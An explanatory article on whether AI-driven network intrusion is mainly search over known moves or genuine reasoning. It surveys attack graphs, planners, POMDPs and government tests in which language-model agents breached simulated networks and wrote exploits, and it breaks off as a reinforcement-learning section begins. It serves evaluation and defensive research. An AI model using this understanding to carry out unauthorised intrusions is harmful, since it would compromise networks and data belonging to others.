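# Is autonomous network intrusion mainly a search problem that inference compute solves?

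## What does it mean to call network intrusion a search problem?

Network intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer network, carried out in several steps towards a goal such as copying protected data. Organisations pay for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. These tests are slow and depend on scarce experts, so since the late 1990s researchers have tried to automate part of the work, often by treating an intrusion as a puzzle that a program can solve by combining moves.

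In 2026 language models began to complete whole simulated intrusions without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April that one model had broken through a small, weakly defended company network built for testing. In December two newer models did the same to a better protected network, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. Models also get further in such tests when they can use more computation. The extra computation may let them try more thoroughly the moves that any specialist could have listed beforehand, or it may let them reason their way to moves that nobody had listed. To tell these apart, we need a definition of "search" strict enough that the claim that intrusion is a search problem could turn out false.

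### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker first gathers information from outside, then identifies the network's exposed services and possible entry points, and then gains a foothold on a machine. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these phases reconnaissance, enumeration and exploitation. It calls the next phase post-exploitation, which includes privilege escalation (gaining greater rights than the foothold came with) and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network). The intrusion ends when the attacker reaches the goal, gives up, or loses access.

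Attackers rarely go through the stages just once in order, because each new machine gives them a new view of the network and they have to repeat some of the learning. Deng and colleagues describe testers as usually exploring the possible entry points broadly, then pursuing a promising path in depth. Throughout, a human tester decides which path deserves more effort and when to drop one. This process resembles search even when described informally, which is part of why people came to see intrusion as a search problem.

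### State, moves, goal test and cost

Automated planning, an old branch of AI, makes this idea precise. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of moves leading to a goal. It needs four things: a state, which describes what the attacker controls and knows at a given moment; an action model, which lists the possible moves with the conditions and effects of each; a goal test, which checks whether a state counts as success; and a cost for each move.

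Take a network of three machines, A, B and C. The attacker controls A and wants C. The action model has three entries:

| Move | Condition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Attacker controls A | Attacker also controls B | 1 |
| B to C | Attacker controls B | Attacker also controls C | 1 |
| A to C | Attacker controls A | Attacker also controls C | 3 |

The starting state is "controls A", and the goal test checks whether the state contains "controls C". A planner compares the direct move, which has a cost of 3, with the route through B, which has a cost of 2, and returns the latter. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) points out that when every move is a hop from one machine to the next and there is a single target, finding the best plan amounts to finding a shortest path, as a navigation program does with roads. Attack graphs, which map how known weaknesses in a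 network combine to reach a goal, also describe moves by their conditions and effects.

The simplicity comes from generously assuming that the planner knows how the machines connect and what each one is running, and that the attacker never loses anything once gained. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) partly relaxes these assumptions. Each move has several possible outcomes, each with a probability, and the attacker tries to maximize the chance of reaching the goal within a budget for moves. In the paper's example, a move succeeds 50% of the time, does nothing 49% of the time, and crashes the target 1% of the time.

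Suppose that in the small network, leaving out the direct move and the crashes, A to B works with probability 0.5 and B to C with probability 0.8. A budget of 2 allows one try at each move, so the attacker reaches C with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A budget of 3 allows one retry. If A to B works on the first try, the attacker has two tries at B to C (0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48). If it works on the second try, the attacker has one (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20). The extra unit of budget therefore raises the total probability of reaching C from 0.40 to 0.68.

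But the calculation assumes that each move fails by chance. Hoffmann describes models in which a move works exactly when the target has the right configuration, so repeating a failed move achieves nothing. The probabilities then describe the attacker's uncertainty about the machines, and the third unit of budget leaves the chance of success at 0.40. Whether more computation helps an attacker therefore depends on why the moves fail, and the same ambiguity affects every experiment in which an AI agent does better with a larger budget.

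### Three activities that share one name

People use "search" for at least three different activities in an intrusion, and much of the disagreement about AI agents comes from failing to distinguish them.

One is ordering, which means choosing a sequence of known moves. The planner did this when it chose the route through B, where only the order of the moves was new.

Another search problem is execution, or finding a working way to carry out a single move. The action model lists the move from A to B but doesn't specify how to make it work on a particular machine, where the attacker may have to try many variants. The security researcher Sean Heelan tested two language models on this kind of problem in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan gave them a vulnerability in a small JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs web code) and asked them to write exploits,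 programs that take advantage of the vulnerability, under a range of protections. The models produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios. An automatic check tested whether each exploit did what it should, so a model could keep trying without human involvement. Heelan argues from results like these that the supply of tokens, the units in which models process text, will come to limit attackers more than the supply of skilled people.

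The last activity is invention, which means devising a move that is not on any list. In the small network, this would be a way from A to C that is missing from the action model. Reordering the three entries cannot produce it. AISI reported behaviour that looks like invention in its December test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments and built their own tools.

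The lines between these categories are not sharp. Heelan's exploits relied on known gaps in the protections, the same ones that human specialists use, but the complete chains were new. Whether that counts as execution or invention depends on how finely one divides the list of moves. A surprising attack is not necessarily an invention either. Speicher and colleagues observe that attack trees, which are hierarchies of attacks written by hand, cannot reveal unexpected attacks that arise from unforeseen combinations of moves. A planner can find such combinations, so a route that surprises the people who built a network may only be an ordering of known moves, worked out more patiently than they did.

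Any intrusion, however ingenious, can also be called search in a trivial sense, because whatever the attacker types is one of all the possible sequences of keystrokes. Writing a novel is search in the same sense. "Intrusion is search" is a claim about the world only if the search runs over moves that a competent person could have written down before the intrusion began.

### Agents, tokens and budgets

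A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It can only produce text, so to act on a network it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and keeps it on task. The harness passes the model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats the cycle. The model and harness together make an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent is always a test of both. It is therefore risky to credit a success or failure to the model alone.

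Inference compute is the computation spent while a trained model works on a task, rather than on training it. It is usually measured by the token budget, the maximum amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and intermediate reasoning toward this budget. Their budgets run to tens of millions of tokens, far more than a model can process at once, so their harness replaces older text with a summary whenever the running text exceeds 130,000 tokens. This process, called compaction, can lose details the model needs later, such as a password, if the summary is poor.

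A tester can use a compute budget for one long attempt or for many shorter ones in parallel. In a long attempt, the agent builds on what it has learned and can fix its mistakes. Parallel attempts each start from scratch, but only one has to succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

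That formula can mislead when applied to an average success rate. An agent that solves 10% of tasks might have a one-in-ten chance on every task, in which case ten attempts at each will solve most of them. Or it might solve the same tenth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts won't help. This is the same distinction as in the three-machine example, with attempts in place of moves.

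Long attempts behave differently from repeated ones in practice. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, find that an agent tends to succeed on a given task after a fairly consistent number of tokens, whereas successes would be more spread out if they came purely by chance. McFadyen and colleagues find that parallel attempts help least on tasks with a persistent environment, where each action changes what the agent faces next. They studied software and mathematics tasks, but an intrusion also takes place in a persistent environment. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on four benchmarks and finds that a single session improves faster than independent attempts at first but more slowly later, so beyond some length it is better to start another session.

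### Two hypotheses and four tests

The search hypothesis is that gains in autonomous intrusion come mainly from exploring more combinations of known moves. The reasoning hypothesis is that they come mainly from better judgement and from devising moves that aren't on any existing list. Ordering known moves is therefore search, and inventing new ones is reasoning. Execution can involve both, because trying variants of a known technique is search, while working out from an error message why the technique failed is reasoning.

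Both claims are about what drives the gains, so a single impressive intrusion cannot show which is right. Four comparisons can provide some evidence.

| Test | Expected if search drives the gains | Expected if reasoning drives the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent more tokens | Success keeps rising as the agent covers more combinations | Success levels off where the agent lacks an idea |
| Give weak and strong models the same extra tokens | Both gain about equally | Strong models gain much more |
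| Attach an external planner to a weak model | Most of the gap to strong models closes | Much of the gap remains |
| Remove the planted route | Success drops, except where listed moves happen to combine | Success survives |

The token test is the easiest to run but the weakest, because longer tasks take more tokens whether or not the agent is searching. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing this effect with inference scaling. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows the effect in security and software tasks. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. An agent that fails on a small budget may simply have had too few tokens to finish.

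Comparing how much different models gain from the same extra tokens is more informative, because only the model changes. AISI and the security company Irregular made this comparison in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, giving older and newer models token budgets well above the usual ones. A large difference between the models' gains would count against the view that tokens add exploration at a fixed rate.

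The work of Deng and colleagues bears most directly on the planner test. They separate failures caused by missing tools or knowledge from planning failures, in which an agent has what it needs but still wanders, forgets or commits too early. They then add a planner that decides which branch to pursue. If a weak model succeeds with the planner, it already had the tools and knowledge it needed but was searching badly. This inference is complicated by the planner's reliance on judgement to estimate how hard each branch will be.

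A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attack and defence. AISI says experts build its ranges by arranging vulnerabilities into sequential chains, so an agent can succeed by following a planted path. The network in AISI's December test had no deliberately planted path, so a model that succeeded there found a route the network's designers had not put in place. To tell whether the individual moves were new or only their combination, someone would have to read the agent's record move by move.

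Even with all four results, the two hypotheses overlap, because good judgement also reduces the amount of search needed. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps and the attacker has ten plausible moves at each, which gives 10^5, or 100,000, possible sequences. An attacker with the judgement to discard all but two moves at each step faces only 2^5, or 32. That reduction, a factor of about 3,000, is far larger than any budget increase in the published tests, so a modest gain in judgement can outweigh any of them, and from outside it will look like faster search. Heelan, whose argument rests on tokens, also concedes that using more of them covers more ground only if the model can already make "sensible decisions that move the search forward".

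Before language models entered the field, Hoffmann called the realistic simulation of a human hacker arguably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, partly because even guessing a password draws on common sense. Judgement of that kind can shrink a list of moves until almost no search remains. But an attacker who only chooses from the list cannot get past a defender who has closed every listed route, while an attacker who can add new moves might.

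## How large is the search, according to attack-graph research?

An attacker who uses only known moves still has to combine them, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the network. Attack-graph researchers have been writing programs to work out these combinations since the 1990s, and the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) says the method became popular in the early 2000s. Even a small network has an enormous number of possible states, yet an ordinary computer can usually find a route through a large network very quickly. The difference comes from what the program has to keep track of and how much information it starts with.

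### The first attack graphs

In the 1990s administrators had scanners, programs that check machines for known weaknesses. A scanner lists weaknesses to fix, but doesn't work out how a weakness on one machine could help an attacker reach another. In 1998 Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed a way to work this out.

Their system needs attack templates, which describe the steps of known or hypothetical attacks and the conditions for each step. It also needs a configuration file, which describes the machines, their software and their connections, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. The system matches the templates to the network, for example by working backwards from a goal, and produces a graph. Each node represents a stage of an attack, roughly which machines the attacker has reached and with what rights. Each edge represents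 a single action, with a weight such as its cost or its chance of success. Any path from start to goal is a possible attack.

Phillips and Swiler gave no running times because they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size. They foresaw the main difficulty, warning that a program could not create a node for every possible subset of machines, even in a small system. Swiler and other colleagues had a working tool by 2001 but demonstrated it on only two machines with five vulnerabilities (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005, *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*).

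### A formal definition, and the first measurements

Sheyner and colleagues formally defined attack graphs in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing reprint in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). An attack graph is a tuple G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ is the set of possible transitions between them, S₀ contains the initial states, and Sₛ contains the states in which the attacker has succeeded. An attack is a sequence of states that starts in S₀, follows a transition in τ at each step, and ends in Sₛ. The paper's algorithm produces graphs that are exhaustive, meaning they cover every possible attack in the model, and succinct, meaning they leave out states from which the attacker can no longer reach the goal.

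Sheyner and colleagues generated these graphs with a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal model of a system always has a given property. They gave it a description of the network and its defences, the conditions and effects of each attack step, and a property such as "the attacker never gains administrator rights on this machine without setting off the alarm". If the property is false, a model checker normally returns a single counterexample, which here is an attack. They modified theirs to return all the attacks as one graph.

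Their first example had two target machines behind a firewall and four kinds of attack step. Describing it took 91 bits, enough for 2^91 states, or about 2.5 × 10^27. Only 101 of those states were reachable, and the program finished in about 5 seconds. The researchers then added two machines, four attack steps, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings. The description grew to 229 bits, and 6,190 states were reachable. The graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, and took 2 hours to build.

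The model checking that searched for attacks took only 5 minutes of those 2 hours. The rest went to constructing the graph that records them, with a procedure that the researchers were still trying to speed up.

Still, attack graphs could grow large even for small networks. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried Sheyner's tool on a network of 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each. The tool ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

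### Why listing every state explodes

In a network of 20 machines, an attacker can have no access, an ordinary user's rights or an administrator's rights on each machine. With three possibilities per machine, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

A modern computer can handle 3.5 billion combinations, which would fit in about 17 gigabytes at two bits per machine, though the edges between them would need far more space. But each additional machine triples the number, so 40 machines give about 12 quintillion combinations (1.2 × 10^19). A realistic state also records more than privileges, which is why Sheyner's example with two target machines needed 91 bits.

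Much of this growth is repetition. Suppose an attacker can break into any of ten machines, and no break-in affects the others. The attacker can break into all ten in 10! (about 3.6 million) different orders, which pass through 2^10 (1,024) states. Ten statements, one for each machine, are enough to describe what the attacker can do. Ou and colleagues identify duplicate paths of this kind as one reason Sheyner's graphs grow so fast, but they add that the graphs could still grow exponentially with the duplicates removed.

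### An attacker who never loses anything

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik found a way around the problem in 2002 by assuming that an attacker never loses a privilege already gained, which is called the monotonicity assumption. In the 20-machine network, an attacker can make at most two gains on each machine, first a user's rights and then an administrator's, so there are at most 40 gains in total. The program can therefore keep one growing list of what the attacker has gained, instead of a node for each of 3.5 billion combinations.

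The program starts with the attacker's initial privileges and goes through the list of possible moves. Whenever a move's conditions hold, it adds the move's effects to the list of gains. Because new gains may have made other moves possible, it repeats the process until a round adds nothing. Every round but the last adds at least one gain, so there can be at most 41 rounds. If the network allows 2,000 different moves, the program makes at most 82,000 checks, which takes a fraction of a second. It can also trace a route back from the goal to the start if it records which move first produced each gain.

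This procedure involves no hard search. Under the assumption, no move can rule out another, so the program never has to choose between moves or undo one. A useless move only wastes a little time.

| Machines | Combinations of privileges | Possible gains | Ordered pairs of machines, counting self-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 40 | 400 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10^47 | 200 | 10,000 |
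| 1,000 | about 10^477 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

According to Lippmann and Ingols, Ammann's method needs as input which machines can contact which others and how, the vulnerabilities on each machine, the attacker's privileges, and the conditions and effects of every exploit. Further algorithms can then extract from the marked-up result a short route to the goal or every exploit that might contribute to reaching it. The demonstration used an artificial network of only three machines and six vulnerabilities, which the researchers analysed by hand, so there were no running times to report.

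The work in Ammann's method is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Ou and colleagues estimate the worst case at N^6 for N machines, though they call this very conservative. *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning and Attack Graphs* (Cody, 2022) lists only N^3 for a tool based on the same approach. Doubling the network multiplies the work by 64 at N^6, but by 8 at N^3. Ammann and colleagues expected their method to handle hundreds of machines at most, and in March 2005 Lippmann and Ingols found no system that had analysed more than 20 machines.

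The logical attack graphs of Ou and colleagues went well beyond that a year later. Each node is a single statement, such as "the attacker can run programs on the file server", instead of a snapshot of the whole network. The inputs are facts about the machines and their connections, published security advisories, and a set of general rules. One rule is that an attacker who controls a machine can contact any other machine the network lets it reach. The program applies the rules until they yield no new statements, then outputs a graph showing which statements depend on which, so an administrator can trace a possible break-in to its causes.

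The method scales because no rule involves more than two machines that can vary freely. A network of N machines therefore gives at most on the order of N^2 ways to apply a rule, so the number of derivation steps and the size of the graph grow no faster than N^2. Looking up statements in a table adds a little more work.

The researchers tested this on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, using a desktop computer with 1 gigabyte of memory. In the worst case, where every machine could contact every other, the running time for N machines grew somewhat faster than N^2 but more slowly than N^3, and the largest runs nearly filled the memory. In a star-shaped network, where all traffic passes through one central machine, adding machines did not enlarge the graph, because the only route to the target ran through the centre. The tests are good evidence about computing time, but they are poor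 evidence about what real networks look like because the simulated networks had the same vulnerabilities on every machine.

Later tools improved on this again. Cody gives a growth rate of N log N, only slightly worse than proportional, for NetSPA, a tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Lippmann and Ingols report that NetSPA's first version, in 2002, needed up to 90 seconds for 17 machines, even with attacks limited to three steps.

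### When attackers do lose things

An exploit can crash the machine it targets, and an attacker who changes a password or disables a service may block a later step. Lippmann and Ingols note that monotone methods have to leave out such attacks or ignore their damaging effects. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* criticizes these methods more broadly as "unable to represent real-world situations" and proposes a compromise between them and model checkers. Defenders who notice an intruder can also take access away, which changes the problem much more than an occasional crash does.

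If moves only require the attacker to have things, the assumption that nothing is lost cannot hide a route that works, but it can add routes that would fail, for instance because the second step needs a machine that the first step crashed. This is acceptable for a defender, because the analysis errs on the side of caution. It is a bigger problem for predicting whether an attacker will get through, because it makes intrusion look easier than it is. Speicher and colleagues point out that AI planners use the same simplification only to estimate roughly how far away the goal is, while they search for a plan in the full problem.

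Ou and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that nearly all attacks stem from how people have configured the network. At that level, they argue, even attacks with destructive side effects can be treated as monotone. This seems right for deciding whether a network has a weakness that someone ought to fix, but it is less convincing for predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed.

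Ammann's method also makes intrusion look harder than it is, because it treats the connections between machines as fixed before the analysis starts. Lippmann and Ingols observe that it cannot represent an attacker who takes over a firewall and changes its rules to open new connections. Opening a connection is a gain for the attacker, so the problem here comes from fixing the connections in advance.

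### One route, the cheapest route, and every route

If monotonicity holds, finding one route takes polynomial time. Without it, finding a route is as hard as planning in general, which is PSPACE-complete when the program has a compact description of the moves. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, although many individual cases are easy.

Finding the route with the lowest total weight can be as quick as finding any route, if each move depends on only one earlier result. This is the shortest-path problem of the three-machine example, and Phillips and Swiler note that standard algorithms solve it in close to linear time, so doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work. The same algorithms can find the route most likely to succeed, if the chances of success at each step are independent. The route's chance of success is then the product of the chances for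 its steps, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which the algorithm can treat as a distance. Because the weights are only estimates, Phillips and Swiler recommend looking at all routes close to the best one.

The route that takes the least effort becomes hard to find when a step has several requirements. Suppose the last step requires a whole set of passwords, and each machine in the network stores some of them. Finding one route is easy, because the attacker can break into every machine. Finding the smallest group of machines that together hold all the passwords is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Defenders face a similar difficulty when they look for the smallest set of attack steps to block. But attackers rarely need the smallest group, and they can usually find a reasonable one quickly by always choosing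 the machine that holds the most passwords they still lack.

Listing every route is impractical even in a small network. If an attacker controls one of 20 machines and wants to reach another, and every machine can contact every other, there are about 1.7 × 10^16 routes that never visit the same machine twice. A computer printing a billion routes per second would need about 200 days to list them all. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the output would be just as long. Ou and colleagues had this problem on a real network of 20 machines when they used an earlier version of their tool that listed attack paths separately.

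Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the work or divide it among computers. *Scalable Attack Graph Generation*, a 2016 paper, distributes the generation of large graphs because exhaustive search is often impractical. *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* tracks only "good" attack paths and acknowledges that an administrator may then choose less than ideal repairs. Cody questions whether an automated attacker needs the full graph. A penetration test usually requires only a few realistic routes, so generating every possible route first means solving a much larger problem than necessary.

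The alarming numbers in attack-graph research mostly concern listing states or routes. They are a poor guide to how hard it is to break in, because an attacker needs only one route that works.

### The cost of the description

Somebody has to write the description that each of these programs starts from, which can take far longer than the analysis. Lippmann and Ingols cite a 2003 thesis by Bilar, who found that working out the conditions and effects of a single vulnerability took between 10 minutes and 2 hours. At that rate, describing the 129 distinct vulnerabilities on Bilar's six workstations would take an expert between 21 and 258 hours.

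Finding out which machines can contact each other is also difficult. A firewall can have thousands of rules, and a scan from one address tests only a few of them. Lippmann and Ingols warn that scanning can therefore badly underestimate the connections in a network, and that an accurate map requires the configuration files of the firewalls and other network equipment. A network's owner can get those files, but an attacker starting from outside usually can't. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, considers attack graphs an unrealistic model of an attacker because they require complete knowledge of the system. Automated planners that work with incomplete knowledge face a much harder problem.

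Researchers have automated part of the description. Speicher and colleagues build most of their model from a network scan and a public vulnerability database, and enter only the layout of the network by hand. This makes the model less accurate, because the databases don't distinguish vulnerabilities that give an attacker greater rights from those that only let the attacker tamper with data. The model treats both as giving full control of the machine. Janse van Rensburg (2018), in an Oxford doctoral thesis on attack graphs, argues that defenders with an accurate, current and detailed model could easily pick out their most critical weaknesses. But attack graphs depend on data that people collected for other purposes.

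A description can also be wrong in ways that no amount of computation will reveal. Lippmann and Ingols discuss an attack graph in which the attacker used a particular program to copy tools onto a compromised server. The analysis concluded that removing this program would protect the target. That conclusion followed correctly from the graph, but the graph omitted many other ways to copy files onto such a server, so removing the program would still have left the network open.

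Cody makes the related point that models built only from vulnerability databases are heavily biased towards known vulnerabilities. An analyst can add a hypothetical weakness to an attack graph, as NetSPA's creator did with zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. The program can then work out how far an attacker could get with the weakness, but it cannot discover whether the weakness exists.

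A computer from 2006 could work out the consequences of known moves across 1,000 simulated machines, so ordering known moves in a fully described network cannot be the reason an AI agent needs millions of tokens to succeed. The agent might spend them learning what the network contains, getting individual moves to work, or looking for moves that nobody has listed. It might also spend many of them ordering moves badly, in text, when a planner with the same information would finish in milliseconds.

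## Why did automated planners fall short on real networks?

An attack graph shows how known weaknesses combine, but someone has to carry out the attack to learn whether it works. From 2005 onwards, researchers tried to automate that step too. They gave descriptions of networks to general-purpose planners, and a few researchers ran the resulting plans on actual machines. The planners often found attacks dozens of steps long within seconds. But *HARMer* (2020), a paper on automating attacks, concludes that only a few of the proposed planning strategies had been used to control an automated attacker. Researchers had tried the others away from real networks.

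### Planning with complete information

Classical planning, the simplest kind, assumes that the planner knows the full starting state and that each action has only one possible outcome. Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, a standard language. As *CVE2AP* (2026) explains, one part of a PDDL description lists general actions with their conditions and effects, and another gives the starting facts and goal of a particular case. The planner turns each general action into many concrete ones. For example, "log in to a machine as a user" becomes a separate action for every pair of machine and user.

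Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005), in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, applied this method to malicious insiders. Their model of a small office included four computers, people, rooms, keys and emails, and it had 56 general actions. The insider, Bob, wanted to read a secret document. In the planner's first plan, Bob recorded network traffic until an administrator logged in, then used the administrator's password to give himself access. The researchers closed that route, and in the next plan Bob read the document over a colleague's shoulder. The planner found seven attacks in this way before none were left, then two more when the researchers made the administrator an accomplice. The nine plans had 18 to 44 steps, and each took under 5 seconds to find.

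The planner spent most of this time preparing concrete actions and little of it searching. The number of concrete actions grows very quickly. An action with nine parameters and three options for each becomes 3^9, or 19,683, concrete actions. The largest test had 231 objects and nearly 200,000 concrete actions, but took less than three minutes. However, the researchers had adjusted their model by hand until the planner handled it well, so these times probably understate how long planning would normally take.

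The model itself caused more trouble. Security experts who reviewed it thought a realistic one would have to be about ten times larger. Boddy and colleagues warn that very detailed models take a lot of labour and go out of date quickly, because even a minor change to the network requires extensive rework. New actions also interact with old ones. For example, a modeller who adds an action for recovering secrets from a disk's temporary storage also has to revisit every existing action that could leave a secret there.

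The company Core Security had a head start on this problem because it already maintained a large catalogue of exploits. Its product Core Impact is a penetration-testing framework, a tool with which a tester can scan machines and launch ready-made exploits. In work first presented in 2010, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013), in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, connected the framework to two planners. Their program translated each exploit's requirements into PDDL, giving actions of this form:

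| Part of the action | Content |
|---|---|
| Parameters | A source machine and a target machine |
| Conditions | The attacker controls the source; the target runs a particular version of an operating system and a particular vulnerable service; the source can connect to that service |
| Effects | The attacker controls the target; the total running time rises by the exploit's average |

An exploit needed a separate action for each operating system it worked on, so about 300 exploits became roughly 1,800 actions. *Using AI Techniques to improve pen testing automation* (Sarraute, 2010) describes how Core Security kept the figures current by running every exploit every night in a laboratory of 748 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running real software.

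The planning went well. With 1,600 actions available, one planner found an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. Attacks that had to pass through twenty machines, one after another, took more than 60 steps, but planning them used no more memory. Doubling the number of actions from 720 to 1,440 multiplied the planning time by 2.2 to 2.6, depending on the planner. The framework then carried out plans against test scenarios, which attack-graph researchers had not done.

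But the planner didn't have to discover the network, because the framework had already gathered the information and the translation program received further details about which machines could connect. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) therefore classes the method as white-box testing, in which the tester starts with a description of the system. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues left planning with incomplete knowledge to future work. They also note that a plan reaches its goal only if all its actions succeed, and even well-tested exploits sometimes fail.

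Core Security used this kind of planning commercially from 2010. According to Hoffmann, who advised the company, the planning was useful in practice mainly for pointing security staff to the most serious weaknesses in a very large system, rather than for carrying out the attacks. Classical planning therefore succeeded as a tool for defenders but fell short as a way to attack networks.

### When the attacker cannot see the network

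Even a network's owner can't keep track of the software on every machine. Core Security's product dealt with this by scanning the whole network first and planning for whichever configuration looked most likely. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann objected in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012) that the scans took time, generated network traffic and still left some uncertainty. They wanted a planner that would scan only when the result might change its next move.

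They modelled the attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard way to describe decisions made without full knowledge of the situation, and it has these components:

| Component | Meaning | In a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | Everything that might be true | What the attacker controls, and the software on each machine |
| Actions, A | What the attacker can do | Scan, try an exploit, or give up |
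| Transitions, T(s, a, s′) | Chance that action a turns state s into s′ | Whether an exploit gives control of the target |
| Observations, O(s′, a, o) | Chance of seeing o after action a leads to s′ | The result of a scan, or an exploit's success or failure |
| Rewards, r(s, a, s′) | Gain or loss from a step | Value of a captured machine, minus the action's cost |
| Initial belief, b₀ | A probability for every state at the start | What the attacker expects to find |

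The attacker can't see the true state, so it keeps a belief, b, which gives each state a probability. After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum is the probability of arriving in s′, the first factor gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In Sarraute and colleagues' model, an action's result depends only on the target's configuration, so a failed exploit rules out every configuration in which it would have worked.

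In one example, the attacker knows two exploits for two different programs, and both fail if the machine has a certain protection switched on. Capturing the machine earns 100 points, and each action subtracts 10. Once a scan shows that the first program is running, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it has an expected value of 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If the first exploit then fails, the protection is probably on. The second exploit's chance of working drops to about 5% and its expected value to −5, so the attacker should give up on this machine. A classical plan can't adapt like this because it fixes every step before the attacker has learned anything.

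The drawback is the number of states. This single machine has 20 in the model, so ten such machines would have about 10 trillion joint states (20^10), and a belief must include a probability for each one.

Sarraute and colleagues get around this by splitting up the network. They first divide it at points that every attack on the area behind must pass through, which doesn't make the plan any worse. Within each remaining part, they compare complete paths to each valuable target and keep the best. Within a group of directly connected machines, they choose one to attack first. They solve a POMDP only for the attack on a single machine, and reuse the solution if the same situation comes up again.

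If the single-machine solutions don't overestimate the attacker, these shortcuts won't either, but they can underestimate it. For example, if one exploit is very likely to work, a good attacker might try it on every machine before trying anything else. The program can't find that strategy because it commits to one machine first.

With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, the method took less than 37 seconds. The researchers could measure how much of the attack's value it lost only on networks of up to six machines, which they could also solve as a single POMDP. The loss averaged 1.96% and was 14.1% at worst. The average rose from roughly zero with one machine to 4.37% with six, so the loss at 100 machines could be considerably larger.

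Their attacker still knew the network's layout and every firewall's rules. It was uncertain only about the software on each machine, and the researchers derived that uncertainty from a simple model of how users install updates, a model they called unrealistic. They also left open whether the method would beat Core Security's existing practice of scanning everything first.

### From path-finding to realistic attackers

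In 2015 Hoffmann arranged these models in a grid, with rows for what the attacker is uncertain about and columns for what its actions can do.

| Attacker's uncertainty | Each action is a hop to another machine | Actions can only add to what the attacker has | Actions can also take things away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Core Security's model | Ammann's attack graphs | The insider model of Boddy and colleagues |
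| Whether actions will succeed | Path-finding where some routes turn out to be blocked | Attack graphs with success probabilities | General planning with uncertain outcomes |
| What the network contains | Path-finding with scans | POMDPs in which the attacker keeps every gain | The POMDP of Sarraute and colleagues |

The models in the top left corner resemble route-finding on a road map. Towards the bottom right, they become more realistic and harder to solve.

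The middle row uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the attacker always knows the current state but not what an action will do. An MDP replaces an exploit's detailed conditions with a single probability, such as 0.3. Planning then takes much less computation, and Core Security already had suitable statistics. But the retry problem from the three-machine example returns, because repeating a failed exploit seems worthwhile even when the target runs the wrong software. To fix this, Hoffmann allows each exploit only once per target. The model still treats exploits as independent, so the attacker in the two-exploit example would learn nothing from its first failure.

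Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017) tried a different compromise in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*. They used contingent planning, which prepares different branches of a plan for different observations.

A realistic model also needs more information from the people who build it. A POMDP has to start from a belief about the network, ideally a real attacker's, and Hoffmann says how to obtain that belief is "still wide open". Speicher and colleagues say that POMDPs scale badly in both modelling and computation. Faster computers help with the computation, but modellers would still need to know what an attacker would expect to find. Even for the most uncertain models, Hoffmann recommends assuming that the attacker knows the network's layout, because uncertainty about it would make both modelling and planning much harder.

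### Learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the modelling work. A program learns which action to choose in each state by trying actions and receiving rewards, so nobody has to tell it how likely each exploit is to work. Schwartz applied this to penetration testing in a purpose-built simulator, in what may have been the first such study.

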